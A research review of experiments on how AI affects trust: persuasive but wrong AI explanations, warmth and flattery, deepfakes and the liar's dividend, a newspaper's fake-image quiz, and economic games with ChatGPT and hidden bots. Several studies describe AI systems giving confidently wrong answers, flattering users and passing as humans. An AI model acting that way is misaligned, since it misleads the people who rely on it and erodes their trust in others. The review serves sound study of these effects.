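A person usually needs some knowledge to give a clear, detailed explanation, and needs time to answer someone's messages thoughtfully all week. The explanation is therefore a reasonable sign of competence, and the attention is a reasonable sign of goodwill. A language model can easily produce both, whether its answer is right or wrong and whether its user is a friend or a fraudster. This makes them much weaker evidence of who deserves trust, just as video is weaker evidence once anyone can fake it, but people may keep interpreting them as they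 always have.

The experiments support this account fairly well for competence. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues had some participants talk with the AI and showed others only a single message stating its answer. Every answer was wrong, but the conversation persuaded 42% of people and the single message persuaded 17%. Fan and colleagues found that misleading explanations worked best when they resembled expert writing, with a neutral tone and references to studies or statistics. The explanations worked worst on easy questions, where people had less need to judge an answer by how it sounded.

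The evidence that warmth makes people trust an AI more is mixed. The week-long experiment is consistent with this idea, since the AI's clearest leads were in emotional trust and connection. Jones and colleagues found that an AI was more likely to persuade people if it flattered them in its first message, but they didn't assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) summarizes earlier research that found warmth nudges people to accept an AI's answers when they are very uncertain. Fan and colleagues, however, found that flattering and sympathetic explanations generally earned less trust than neutral ones.

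The largest test found that making a chatbot more humanlike had no overall effect on trust. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in six countries talk with a chatbot about everyday subjects. The researchers randomly varied how human its style was and how warmly it behaved, then had each person play a trust game with it. People sent practically the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but a small difference. People wrote more to the most humanlike version and rated it as more human, but not as more competent.

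Some countries differed from the average. Brazilians reported more trust in humanlike versions, while Japanese participants reported less trust in one of them. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues treat these differences as exploratory because only about 100 people per country used each version.

Warmth may build trust mainly when people think a person is behind it. Gressel's volunteers believed somebody was giving up time to listen to them, which would have been a sign of goodwill. Schimmelpfennig's participants knew they were talking to a chatbot, so they could infer little from its friendliness about whether anyone wished them well. This would explain both results, but the experiments also differed in other ways, including their length. A better test would be to give everyone the same attentive AI partner for a week and tell only half of them it was an AI. If this explanation is right, disclosure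 would remove much of the trust that comes from warmth but less of the trust that comes from fluency, because Jones's participants followed their adviser even though nearly all of them recognized it as an AI.

### Trust in other people afterwards

People who join a study expect the researchers to keep them safe, so a volunteer may install an app for a partner in a university experiment but refuse the same request from a stranger online. Jones and colleagues also paid nothing for correct answers, and someone with money or health at stake might have checked the advice more carefully. For both reasons, misplaced trust may be more common in these experiments than elsewhere. However, fraudsters can spend months on a victim and choose people who are lonely, which could make misplaced trust more common outside the experiments. Experiments on sycophantic advice and records of real fraud provide separate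 evidence about such cases.

None of these experiments shows whether people who have trusted a deceptive AI later trust other people less. Fan and colleagues asked participants about their trust in AI before and after the 40 questions, but a person can lose trust in AI without losing trust in other people. Most participants gave the same answer both times, about 10% moved from "somewhat trust" to "neutral", and about 11% moved the other way.

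Gressel and colleagues came closer to measuring social trust. They gave volunteers a baseline questionnaire about trust in people generally, but they report no second measurement after telling the volunteers about the AI. One volunteer said afterwards, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." That person might be slower to answer the next stranger who writes, be wary only of strangers online, or soon forget about it. Repeating the questionnaire a month later would have helped show which, especially with a comparison group whose partners had both been human.

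## Experiments on trust in news and public evidence

Trust in news is easier to test than trust in strangers, because researchers can show thousands of people the same video or headline and compare their answers. Several teams have used this method to test whether people who see a fake, or are only warned about fakes, later doubt things that are true.

### A fake Obama and uncertain viewers

Vaccari and Chadwick (2020) ran one of the first experiments with a political deepfake. They used a video published in April 2018 by BuzzFeed, an American media company. In the video, a synthetic Barack Obama calls Donald Trump a crude name, and then a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is speaking. The researchers showed 2,005 people in Britain either the full video or one of two cuts that ended before the reveal, then asked whether Obama had ever called Trump that name.

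| Version | Answered "yes" | Answered "don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| 4-second cut | 14.9% | 35.1% |
| 26-second cut | 16.4% | 36.9% |
| Full video with the reveal | 16.9% | 27.5% |

The shortened clips deceived no more people than the full video did, but they left more people unsure. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, even after Vaccari and Chadwick accounted for their earlier trust in it. The researchers concluded that deepfakes may do more damage by spreading uncertainty than by deceiving people.

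That idea has persisted, although the evidence for it is weak. The cut versions made people about 8.5 percentage points more likely to be unsure, and unsure people scored 0.175 points lower on a four-point trust scale. Multiplying the two gives a loss of only 0.015 points on average, and trust was almost the same whichever version people had watched. Vaccari and Chadwick randomized which video people watched but could not randomize who was unsure, so some other trait of the people who answered "don't know" may explain their lower trust. A few may have been unsure only because nobody can know what Obama says in private.

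### The liar's dividend

In 2019, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a guilty person gains by calling true evidence fake once people know that convincing fakes exist. In the earlier example of the bribery video, common fakes made even a genuine recording much weaker evidence, so a guilty politician benefits even without denying it. Calling the video fake should add little, because an innocent politician would do the same, but it could help if viewers hadn't considered that the video might be fake.

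*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) describes how Spain's foreign minister responded in 2017 to photographs of police violence in Catalonia by mentioning fake photographs from 2012 and asking for patience. He could raise doubt without showing that any particular picture was false. People sometimes doubt true material even when no one has lied about it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), which is about the war in Sudan, calls true material a "perceived deepfake" if people reject it because they think AI made it.

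Schiff and colleagues tested the liar's dividend in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults. They ran the first three in February, April and October 2021 and the last two in November 2022. Each participant learned about a real offensive or embarrassing remark by a former Democratic or Republican politician. Most read a report of the remark, but in two of the experiments some watched a video. In four of the experiments, the politician then either stayed silent or gave one of two replies that the researchers had made up. In one reply, the politician stressed how hard it is to know what is true amid so much misinformation, and in the other, the politician blamed political opponents and appealed to supporters.

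Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician. The table shows the gain in support compared with silence in the two experiments that used both written reports and video. Gains are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. Psychologists who study politics usually call 0.1 a small effect and 0.2 a medium one.

| Evidence and reply | February 2021 | November 2022 |
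|---|---|---|
| Written report, "hard to know what is true" | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Written report, blaming opponents | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Video, "hard to know what is true" | no clear gain | no clear gain |
| Video, blaming opponents | no clear gain | 0.14 |

For written reports, the dividend was large enough to matter in an election. In February 2021, 44% of those who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a reply calling it misinformation. Schiff and colleagues had expected the reply that blamed opponents to work mainly on the politician's own party. Its effect was largest there (0.28), but it also raised support among members of the other party (0.17).

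The first experiments found no clear change in whether participants believed the story after the politician's denial, though the question was ambiguous. When Schiff and colleagues asked more precisely in one of the November 2022 experiments, belief that the politician had really made the remark fell from 44% to about 35%. Some of the extra support may have come from people who did not believe the denial but liked a politician who stood up to the press.

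A more serious difficulty is that lying politicians gained from denials long before deepfakes. Of the five experiments, only the one from October 2021, with 2,996 people, addresses this. It compared a claim of misinformation with a plain denial and with an apology. The claim earned 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but only 0.06 more than the plain denial, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.167). Schiff and colleagues accept that the dividend may therefore be no larger today than it has always been. They also suggest that plain denials may work better now that everyone has heard of fake news, but their experiment could not test this.

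The same experiment suggests how honesty can support institutional trust. Participants trusted the media more after a politician apologized for a scandal than after the politician called the story misinformation (by 0.12 standard deviations) or simply denied it (by 0.09). In the other four experiments, claims of misinformation did not lower trust in the media compared with silence. The most likely explanation is therefore that the apology raised trust, because a politician who admits to a scandal confirms that the reporters were right.

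Falsely calling a story fake may still reduce trust in the media. Only 23% to 33% of participants who saw no reply said they trusted the media, so trust had little room to fall. Each participant also read only one claim, whereas a real politician may repeat the accusation for years with help from friendly broadcasters.

Fact-checks offer some protection. In the April 2021 experiment, the politician's claim of misinformation no longer raised support when participants also read a statement rejecting it. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, calls fact-checking a viable strategy on this evidence. However, even without a fact-check, the gain in that part of the experiment was only 0.08 standard deviations and barely distinguishable from zero, so there was little to remove. The fact-check also came immediately after the lie, whereas outside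 a survey a correction may come days later and reach fewer people.

The choice of scandals limits how far these results apply. All four politicians had left office, and their offences were remarks, not crimes. Voters might be less likely to change their minds about a politician they know well, or more eager to accept an excuse for one they love.

### Whether video still resists denial

Schiff and colleagues think that claims of fakery mostly failed against video because people find it more believable than text. Rini's argument that watching a recording is like seeing the event suggests the same. The wording of the claims may also have contributed. The politician only had to deny a written report, but in response to a video had to allege that somebody had gone to the trouble of making a deepfake.

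The one exception was the November 2022 experiment, in which blaming opponents also worked against video. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in February 2021. But the experiment took place just after the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was strong, and it recruited participants through a different company. Any of these differences could explain the change.

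Since then, video fakes have become much easier to make. *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material* (Grohmann, Halle and Appel, 2026) reports a newer test, run in early 2024 with 182 people in Germany, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Half then read a made-up statement in which the politician apologized, and half read one in which the politician called the video a deepfake.

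On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the politicians' leadership ability at 4.1 and 4.4 after the false deepfake claim, compared with about 3 after an apology. They were also more inclined to think that someone had manipulated the video, but this suspicion accounted for only about a sixth of the politicians' gain in the researchers' analysis. Much of the rest may have come from the apology lowering ratings, since apologizing meant admitting to being drunk at work.

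This result is compatible with the earlier one. Schiff and colleagues compared a false claim about a video with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with a confession. A politician who calls a genuine video fake might do no better than by staying silent, but still do much better than by confessing. An experiment with all three responses would test this, preferably using participants who can vote for the politician and taking the video fakes of 2026 into account.

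Grohmann and colleagues found no effect of the deepfake claim on trust in the media, but their sample was too small to detect a modest effect. Participants who thought the clip was manipulated trusted the media less. Doubting one video may lead people to doubt other news, or people who already distrust the media may be quicker to call a video fake.

People tend to believe video, which makes it hard for guilty politicians to dismiss real footage and for innocent ones to recover from fakes. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested invented scandals about an innocent politician on 2,085 people. Fake videos damaged the politician's reputation, but fake written reports did not. A crudely edited video did as much harm as a deepfake. Journalists' fact-checks reduced the damage.

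### The Süddeutsche Zeitung quiz

People who say they trust the news less may still read just as much of it. To find out, researchers need data on what people do after the survey ends, which a newspaper can provide.

For *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (2026), Campante, Durante and colleagues worked with *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, a respected Munich daily that had about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024 and employs one of the four researchers. Between 25 February and 9 March 2025, the newspaper invited readers to take a short quiz, by e-mail or a pop-up on its website, and 17,199 people took it. A random half saw three pairs of images and had to say which ones AI had generated. The other half saw similar pairs of real photographs and had to say in which countries they were taken.

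The AI quiz was meant to be discouraging, and readers got 28% of its questions right, compared with 88.4% in the country quiz. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would have scored about 25%.

Afterwards, readers who had taken the AI quiz were 0.31 standard deviations more concerned about misinformation than the others. They also trusted every news source in the survey slightly less, including *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the public broadcasters, the tabloid *Bild*, Instagram, TikTok and X. Trust fell by about 0.05 standard deviations, according to figures that Campante and colleagues presented in July 2026. For *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, it fell by only 0.02 points, from 2.91 on a scale that ran up to 3.

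The abstract of their 2025 working paper of the same title gave the fall in trust as 0.1 standard deviations, twice the 2026 figure. The difference probably comes from how they combined the sources, not from new data. Their 2026 tables imply that trust in each source fell by 0.04 to 0.07 standard deviations, while average trust across the sources, which varies less from reader to reader, fell by about 0.09. The loss was small by either measure, and the other main results hardly changed between versions.

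The newspaper could track what about 6,000 of the quiz-takers did afterwards. In the first three days, those who had taken the AI quiz visited its pages about 2.5% more often than the comparison group. The difference shrank steadily and was no longer clear after five days. The effect on subscriptions lasted longer. After five months, roughly 2.9% of the AI group had cancelled, nearly a third fewer than the 4.1% in the comparison group. Campante and colleagues estimate that a change of this size would be worth €456,000 a year to the newspaper.

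Readers therefore came to rely on the newspaper a little more even though they trusted it a little less. The extra visits were mostly to political and economic news, and visits to sport did not increase, so the quiz doesn't seem to have simply made people want to browse. The amount readers said they would pay for news did not change, but more of them kept paying.

In February 2026, about a year after the quiz, a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern about misinformation (−0.017 standard deviations, *p* = 0.767) and no clear effect on trust in any of the news sources. This suggests that the worry wore off, but the survey can't show that the people who were worried in 2025 had calmed down, because it used a different sample. It was also a poor test of trust in *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, because respondents gave the newspaper an average of 2.997 out of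 3, which left almost no room for the quiz to have made a difference.

The quiz-takers were unusually loyal readers even in 2025. About 94% subscribed, and nearly half were 60 or older. The increase in visits came almost entirely from people who already read the newspaper heavily, while light readers' visits did not change. When Campante and colleagues registered the trial, they planned to compare the two groups but did not predict which would respond more. Someone who trusts no newspaper has nowhere comparable to turn after failing such a quiz, and an experiment on subscribers can't rule out that such a person would give up on news altogether.

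### How a newspaper can gain readers while losing trust

Campante took the idea for the experiment from economics. beSpacific's *Trusted news sites may benefit in an internet full of AI-generated fakes* quotes him as saying that if trustworthiness "becomes really scarce, then it becomes very valuable". In the model he built with his colleagues, each news outlet is a source of signals about the world. Readers want accurate signals, so demand for an outlet falls as its error (the variance of its signal, *σ*) rises.

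AI fakes add an amount *Δ* to the error of every ordinary outlet. A trustworthy outlet that checks its material can keep some of the fakes out, so its error rises by only *αΔ*, where *α* is between 0 and 1. If *σ*ₒ is the error of an ordinary outlet and *σ*ₜ that of the trustworthy one, the trustworthy outlet's lead in accuracy becomes

(*σ*ₒ + *Δ*) − (*σ*ₜ + *αΔ*) = (*σ*ₒ − *σ*ₜ) + (1 − *α*)*Δ*

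Suppose a good newspaper starts with an error of 1 and its rival with an error of 3. Fakes add 2 to the rival's error but only a quarter as much to the newspaper's (*α* = 0.25), so the newspaper's error rises to 1.5 and the rival's to 5. Readers now have good reason to trust the newspaper less than before, but they also have more reason to choose it over the rival, because the gap between the two errors has grown from 2 to 3.5.

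The newspaper gains only if it is good enough at checking its material. If *α* were 1, fakes would harm both outlets equally, and the model predicts that demand for good newspapers would fall too. Readers must also know which outlets check their material. The liar's dividend threatens this, because a politician who calls true reports fake is trying to convince people that the careful newspaper is no better than the rest.

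The experiment's results fit the model but test only part of it. Campante and colleagues tracked visits only to *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, so they can't tell whether its readers spent less time on sources they trusted less. The quiz also taught readers that fakes are hard to spot, but didn't show that the newspaper was any better at spotting them. Readers may have assumed that it was, as subscribers to a respected newspaper are unusually likely to do.

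In an extension of the model, trustworthy outlets can charge higher prices as misinformation grows, while untrustworthy ones have to charge less. The higher prices would help trustworthy newspapers pay their reporters. But people who can't afford a subscription would have to rely on the sources that fakes have damaged most, and would have good reason to distrust much of what they read.

### Whether AI literacy teaches discernment or only doubt

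The *Süddeutsche Zeitung* quiz showed readers that they could not spot fakes, but did not teach them how to do so. In September and October 2025, Campante and colleagues ran a second trial with the newspaper, registered as *Information Interventions about Deepfakes and their Impact on News Consumption* (2025). They planned to include about 150,000 subscribers, up from an initial 100,000 or so. One third were to receive an e-mail with an article that combined a quiz on AI-generated videos with advice on what to look for. Another third would get a link to an ordinary article, and the rest would get no e-mail.

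The registry entry, last updated in October 2025, contains no results, and the July 2026 presentation doesn't mention the trial. The trial's main outcomes are visits and subscriptions, so any results may show more about the newspaper's business than about whether its readers learned to tell real videos from fake ones.

A smaller experiment did measure discernment, and found that a warning increased doubt but not discernment. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to produce political disinformation, such as a fake report that Vladimir Putin had been convicted of war crimes. Another learned how the same tools can make art, such as a poem. The third group watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether the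 events in four genuine news items and four false, AI-made ones had really happened.

People who had seen the disinformation video called more items fake, whether or not the items were genuine. The odds of calling an item fake rose by 16%, equivalent to the probability rising from 50% to about 54%. Their ability to tell genuine items from fake ones did not improve. On a score where zero means pure guessing, they averaged 0.14, compared with 0.12 for people who had watched no video. Many wrote after the video that they were scared and no longer knew what to believe.

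As with the pleas for help, such doubt does more harm when most items are genuine, as most news is. If 475 of 500 stories are true, someone who becomes four percentage points likelier to call any story fake will wrongly reject 19 more true stories and correctly reject only one more false one. (If they then check the stories they doubt, some of that harm disappears, but Tulin and colleagues did not measure checking.)

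The art video had no clear effect, but the group that watched it also did not differ clearly from the disinformation group. So it is unclear whether the talk of disinformation caused the doubt, or whether learning what the tools can do would be enough to cause it.

Labels, like warnings, can make people doubt accurate news. In experiments by Altay and colleagues, reported by The Decoder, people found headlines labelled "AI-generated" less credible, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. When the researchers explained what the term meant, only some of the explanations left people sceptical. Explaining on the label exactly what the AI did might therefore do less damage to trust in accurate news.

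*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) tested several short, simple lessons on 1,200 Americans. The best raised people's ability to identify deepfake images by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real ones. Neither the Canadian video nor an "AI-generated" label made people better at telling real from fake.

Two differences may explain why these lessons succeeded where the Canadian video failed. First, the video contained no advice on how to recognize a fake, so it gave people a reason to be suspicious but no way to decide what to suspect. Second, the American participants had to judge images, while the Canadians had to decide whether an event had taken place, such as a court convicting Putin, and practice in examining images doesn't teach people that.

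Advice about what fakes look like also has to be updated as fakes improve. In *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025) asked 1,361 people in Switzerland to judge ten-second clips by their visual features, and participants struggled to identify high-quality deepfakes. Someone who has learned to look for badly drawn hands may trust a fake because its hands look right.

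## Experiments on reciprocity when AI may be involved

Someone who lends money, shares work or gives way on a narrow road has to guess how another person will behave. Guessing is harder when that person can let a machine decide for them. Several teams have tested this by having people play games for real money and varying what the players knew about the machine.

### ChatGPT decides and a person gets the money

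For *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) recruited 3,552 people online. Of these, 2,905 played five economic games in pairs, and the other 647 tried to tell human decisions from AI ones. In each interaction, ChatGPT could decide for one of the two players. That player still received the game's payout, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly cost a person money.

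The games tested different parts of dealing with a stranger:

- In the *trust game*, the first player could send 2 coins, which tripled to 6.
- In the *prisoner's dilemma*, both players earned 5 if both cooperated and 3 if neither did. A player who defected against a cooperator earned 8 and left the other with 1.
- In the *stag hunt*, both earned 8 if both cooperated and 4 if neither did. A lone cooperator earned 1 and the other player 5.
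- In the *coordination game*, players earned more if they chose the same planet from a list of five.
- In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposed how to split 10 coins, and both got nothing if the other refused.

In some groups, ChatGPT took over at random half the time, and in others the player chose whether to delegate. In both cases, the partner made two decisions, one for a human opponent and one for ChatGPT. In the remaining groups, players could delegate secretly, so the partner made a single decision without knowing whether the opponent was a human or ChatGPT.

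When people knew that ChatGPT was deciding, they behaved worse in all five games:

| Decision | Human deciding for the other player | ChatGPT deciding for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Sent coins in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Coins returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
| Chose the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |
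| Coins offered in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

Dvorak and colleagues combined the decisions into an index from 0 to 1. The index fell from 0.69 to 0.65 (about 0.2 standard deviations) when ChatGPT took over at random. When the other player could choose to delegate, the gap was about twice as large (0.71 versus 0.63). In an earlier version, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), they estimated that two people who each treated the other as they treated ChatGPT would earn 6% less on average.

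People who did not know whether they faced a human or ChatGPT scored 0.71, no lower than people who knew they faced a human. Although most of them expected other players to delegate often, they seem to have given their partners the benefit of the doubt.

Players delegated 41% of their decisions when they could do so secretly and 38% when their partner would know. They most often delegated the decision whether to trust, at 55% in secret and 51% openly. These rates may be higher than they would be elsewhere, because players who delegated did not have to write a short justification.

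The evidence on reciprocity is less clear than the table suggests. Dvorak and colleagues found that people returned about 8% fewer coins, but the fall in their reciprocity index was not significant (0.63 to 0.62, *p* = 0.082). The index also counts the smallest offer people would accept in the ultimatum game, which rose slightly when ChatGPT made the offer and partly offset the fall in returns. The number of coins returned is the more direct measure of reciprocity.

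Some of the distrust was a mistake. ChatGPT always cooperated in the stag hunt, so a player who refused to cooperate with it earned 5 coins instead of 8 and cut the other person's earnings from 8 to 1. But ChatGPT returned little in the trust game, so people's reluctance to send it money was more reasonable there. Players didn't learn the results between games, so they couldn't correct their mistakes.

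The design may also have exaggerated the effect of disclosure. Asking someone to decide once for a human and once for ChatGPT suggests that the two answers should differ. A cleaner test would tell some players that they face ChatGPT and others that they face a human.

The 647 judges who saw only decisions detected ChatGPT better than chance in just one game, the prisoner's dilemma, where they were right 56% of the time. Written justifications helped judges in every game but one, because ChatGPT's justifications tended to be more technical. The experiment used a version from January 2023, and newer models would probably be harder to detect.

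### Generous bots that people took for humans

In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues studied how hidden bots affect people's beliefs about one another. Their 675 participants played a version of the trust game with a choice of partner. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points, asked two candidates a question, and read their replies. The selector could then keep the points or send all of them, tripled to 30, to one candidate. The candidates changed each round, so selectors could learn about candidates in general but not build a relationship with one.

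The first study compared 15 all-human groups with 15 groups in which half the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did not tell participants about the bots and gave the bots no strategy. The bots were more generous than the humans in their groups, returning 19.1 points on average compared with 11.4.

The bots were also easy to recognize, because their messages were about two and a half times as long as the humans' messages. A longer version of the work, *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), reports that a selector who always picked the longer reply would have chosen a bot in 95% of the rounds that offered one. The actual selectors chose humans and bots about equally often.

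Selectors misjudged both bots and humans. They expected only 13.7 points from the bots. Their expectations of humans were accurate at first, but by the last round they expected 13.7 points from humans, who were returning only 9.7. Jiang and colleagues conclude that selectors credited humans with the bots' kindness. More than half of the growth in their overestimate of humans came from humans returning less as the game went on, and the rest came from selectors expecting more. In the all-human groups, selectors' beliefs stayed close to what candidates returned, so the hidden bots seem to have kept selectors from noticing that human candidates were returning less.

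This is misplaced trust in people, caused by machines that behaved well. It cost the selectors money, since they missed the best choice in 43% of rounds, compared with 32% in the all-human groups. Jiang and colleagues warn that untrustworthy people could exploit such trust until it collapses. Their experiment shows no collapse, although selectors in the mixed groups invested slightly less often (86% of rounds against 93%, *p* = 0.066). Human candidates in the mixed groups returned about as much as those in the all-human groups, so there was no clear loss of reciprocity either.

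In the second study, everyone knew that some candidates might be bots, and in half of the groups an icon showed which ones were. Selectors who saw the icons chose humans 59% of the time in the first two rounds but only 42% of the time in the last five, because they had learned how much the bots returned. They lost 2.7 points on average to poor choices, compared with 3.9 in the groups without icons. The longer version adds a third study with twice as many rounds, bringing the total to 975 participants, and broadly confirms the pattern.

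Disclosure made selectors' beliefs about the bots more accurate, but it also led them to shift investments from people to machines. The human candidates did not respond by becoming more generous. If the same happened in real life, labeling bots could reduce misplaced trust but also lead people to deal with one another less, which is the kind of substitution that critics of care robots fear.

### The penalty for using AI, and for admitting it

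People may also turn against those who use AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), Niszczota and Grützner tested whether people would pay to punish such users. A first group of participants counted emojis in five pictures, such as frogs hidden among broccoli, and could earn a bonus of £1. Some could press a button to see a language model's answer, which was always correct.

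A second group of 491 people from Britain then each received 40 pence, which they could keep or spend on destroying the bonuses of people from the first group. Each penny spent destroyed five pence of the target's bonus and brought the spender nothing. The second group saw a record of how often some targets had used the model, but saw only self-reported use for the others.

| Tasks done with the model | Bonus destroyed, use on record | Bonus destroyed, use self-reported |
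|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.7% | 11.5% |
| 1 | 13.7% | 14.9% |
| 3 | 24.6% | 23.8% |
| 5 | 35.8% | 32.3% |

On average, participants destroyed 36% of the bonus of a person who had used the model for every task. They destroyed 9.8% when the person had never had access to it, since some participants destroy money whatever the other person has done. The rules allowed everyone with access to the model to use it, so participants were not punishing cheating. Niszczota and Grützner attribute the punishment to a belief that people should earn rewards through effort. Participants' ratings fit this explanation, because those who thought a person was lazier destroyed more of that person's bonus.

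The first row of the table is the part that concerns deception. People who said that they had not used the model lost slightly more than people whose record proved it, which suggests that participants suspected some of them of lying. Niszczota and Grützner describe a "lose-lose dynamic" in which both using AI and denying it bring sanctions. That is too strong for the denials. The difference was under two percentage points, and people who denied using the model did not lose clearly more than people who had no access to it. The experiment also made suspicion likelier than usual by showing these denials alongside admissions from other people. (Outside the laboratory, where nobody keeps a record of who used AI, such suspicion has more room to grow.)

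Destroying a stranger's money is unusual, and participants could not reward anyone instead. But people can lose trust in someone in ordinary situations. Across 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than people who did not. According to the University of Arizona's news report, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025), students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when an advertisement disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less.

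Trust still fell when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result, and it fell whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, because people saw AI use as a departure from the proper way to do the job. If this explanation is right, disclosing AI use reduces trust for much the same reason as disclosing any other frowned-upon shortcut, and the effect should shrink wherever AI becomes an accepted way of working.

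*The transparency dilemma* measures trust in the person who used AI, so it doesn't show whether a student who distrusts one professor becomes warier of others. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a study of AI use in news writing, found an exception to the pattern. A detailed disclosure lowered readers' trust, but a one-line disclosure did not.

### Turn-taking between drivers who know about the automation

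In all these experiments, someone's use of AI was hidden, uncertain or held against them. *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) tested a simpler kind of machine, without deception. The 300 participants worked in pairs, each steering a small robot car over the internet. The two cars drove towards each other on a single road for ten rounds, and whoever arrived faster earned more. To avoid a crash, at least one driver had to leave the road, which cut the car's speed by 75%.

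The fair solution is to take turns. Suppose a player earns 10 for a clear run and 6 for giving way. A pair that takes turns then averages 8 each. If both always give way they earn 6 each, and if they crash they earn nothing.

Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, which gave drivers more time but left the decision to them. Others swerved automatically at the last moment, so a driver who went straight no longer risked a head-on crash. If the automatic swerve costs 4, the same as giving way, going straight earns 10 when the other driver gives way and 6 when neither does. Giving way earns 6 at best, so a selfish driver has no reason to do it, and two selfish drivers earn 6 each instead of the 8 they could average by taking turns.

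Everyone knew what both cars could do. Half of the pairs could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead" and "Thank you!" The table shows how often drivers gave way as part of taking turns:

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, drivers rarely took turns even in ordinary cars, so automatic steering could reduce reciprocity only slightly. It did more harm when drivers could send messages, which would otherwise have made reciprocity possible. Drivers with automatic steering seldom sent any, presumably because they had nothing to negotiate.

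In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs drove five rounds with automatic steering and then five without it. Shirado and colleagues report that the harmful effects persisted in the last five rounds, even though giving way had become worthwhile again. In an essay for *The Economist*, *We need to focus more on the social effects of AI* (2023), Christakis adds that these drivers crashed more often. Five rounds are too few to show how long turn-taking takes to recover.

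Reciprocity can therefore decline without deception. Nobody held a false belief about the cars or had reason to think worse of the other driver. Automatic steering had taken over the decision that would have let drivers do each other a favour. Whether this counts as harm depends on what the favour was for. Automatic steering also reduced collisions while it was on, and *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (2025), a follow-up with 240 people, found that it improved drivers' performance even as it made them more self-interested. The harm is clearest when the automation is absent and people still need the habit of reciprocating that it displaced.

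Deception can do damage of its own, though. Christakis describes an experiment in which 1,024 people in 64 groups could contribute to something that benefited everyone. More than 60% did so at first. The researchers then added a few bots that contributed nothing and that the players took for humans, and eventually people stopped cooperating altogether. Hidden bots that cooperated had the opposite effect and made people kinder.

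Labelling the bots might not have prevented this. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) used bots that always cooperated, never cooperated, or copied others, and found that people's cooperation depended on how their group behaved, not on whether a partner was labelled as AI. Players saw only anonymous group totals, which may have made the label easy to forget. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation was slightly more common in the AI condition than in the human condition.

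Harrell and Traeger (2025) provide the most direct evidence of effects on people outside the original exchange. They told some of their 4,171 participants that they were playing with a bot and others that they were playing with a human, then gave them all a new human partner. People who had played with a bot cooperated less with it, and afterwards also cooperated less with the new person. The bot's behaviour also mattered. This suggests that people's lower cooperation with a known machine can carry over to the next human they meet, even when nobody has concealed anything.

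### Whether hiding the machine is better for cooperation

In Dvorak's results, people cooperated less when they knew about the AI and as much as ever when they were unsure, which creates a conflict between honesty and cooperation. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues found the same conflict earlier, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (2019). They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a human or a bot, and told half the truth about their partner and the other half the opposite. Bots were better than humans at keeping people cooperative, but only when people thought they were human. People who believed their partner was a bot cooperated about ten percentage points less, whatever the partner really was.

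The same conflict appears in friendship-like conversation. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) found that an AI made people feel closer than a human partner did, but only when they thought the AI was human.

General familiarity with AI does not seem to be enough to make the penalty fade. People who had used ChatGPT were no kinder to it in Dvorak's games, and Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among frequent users, although a favourable attitude to technology reduced it. However, regular users of language models punished heavy use less in the money-burning experiment.

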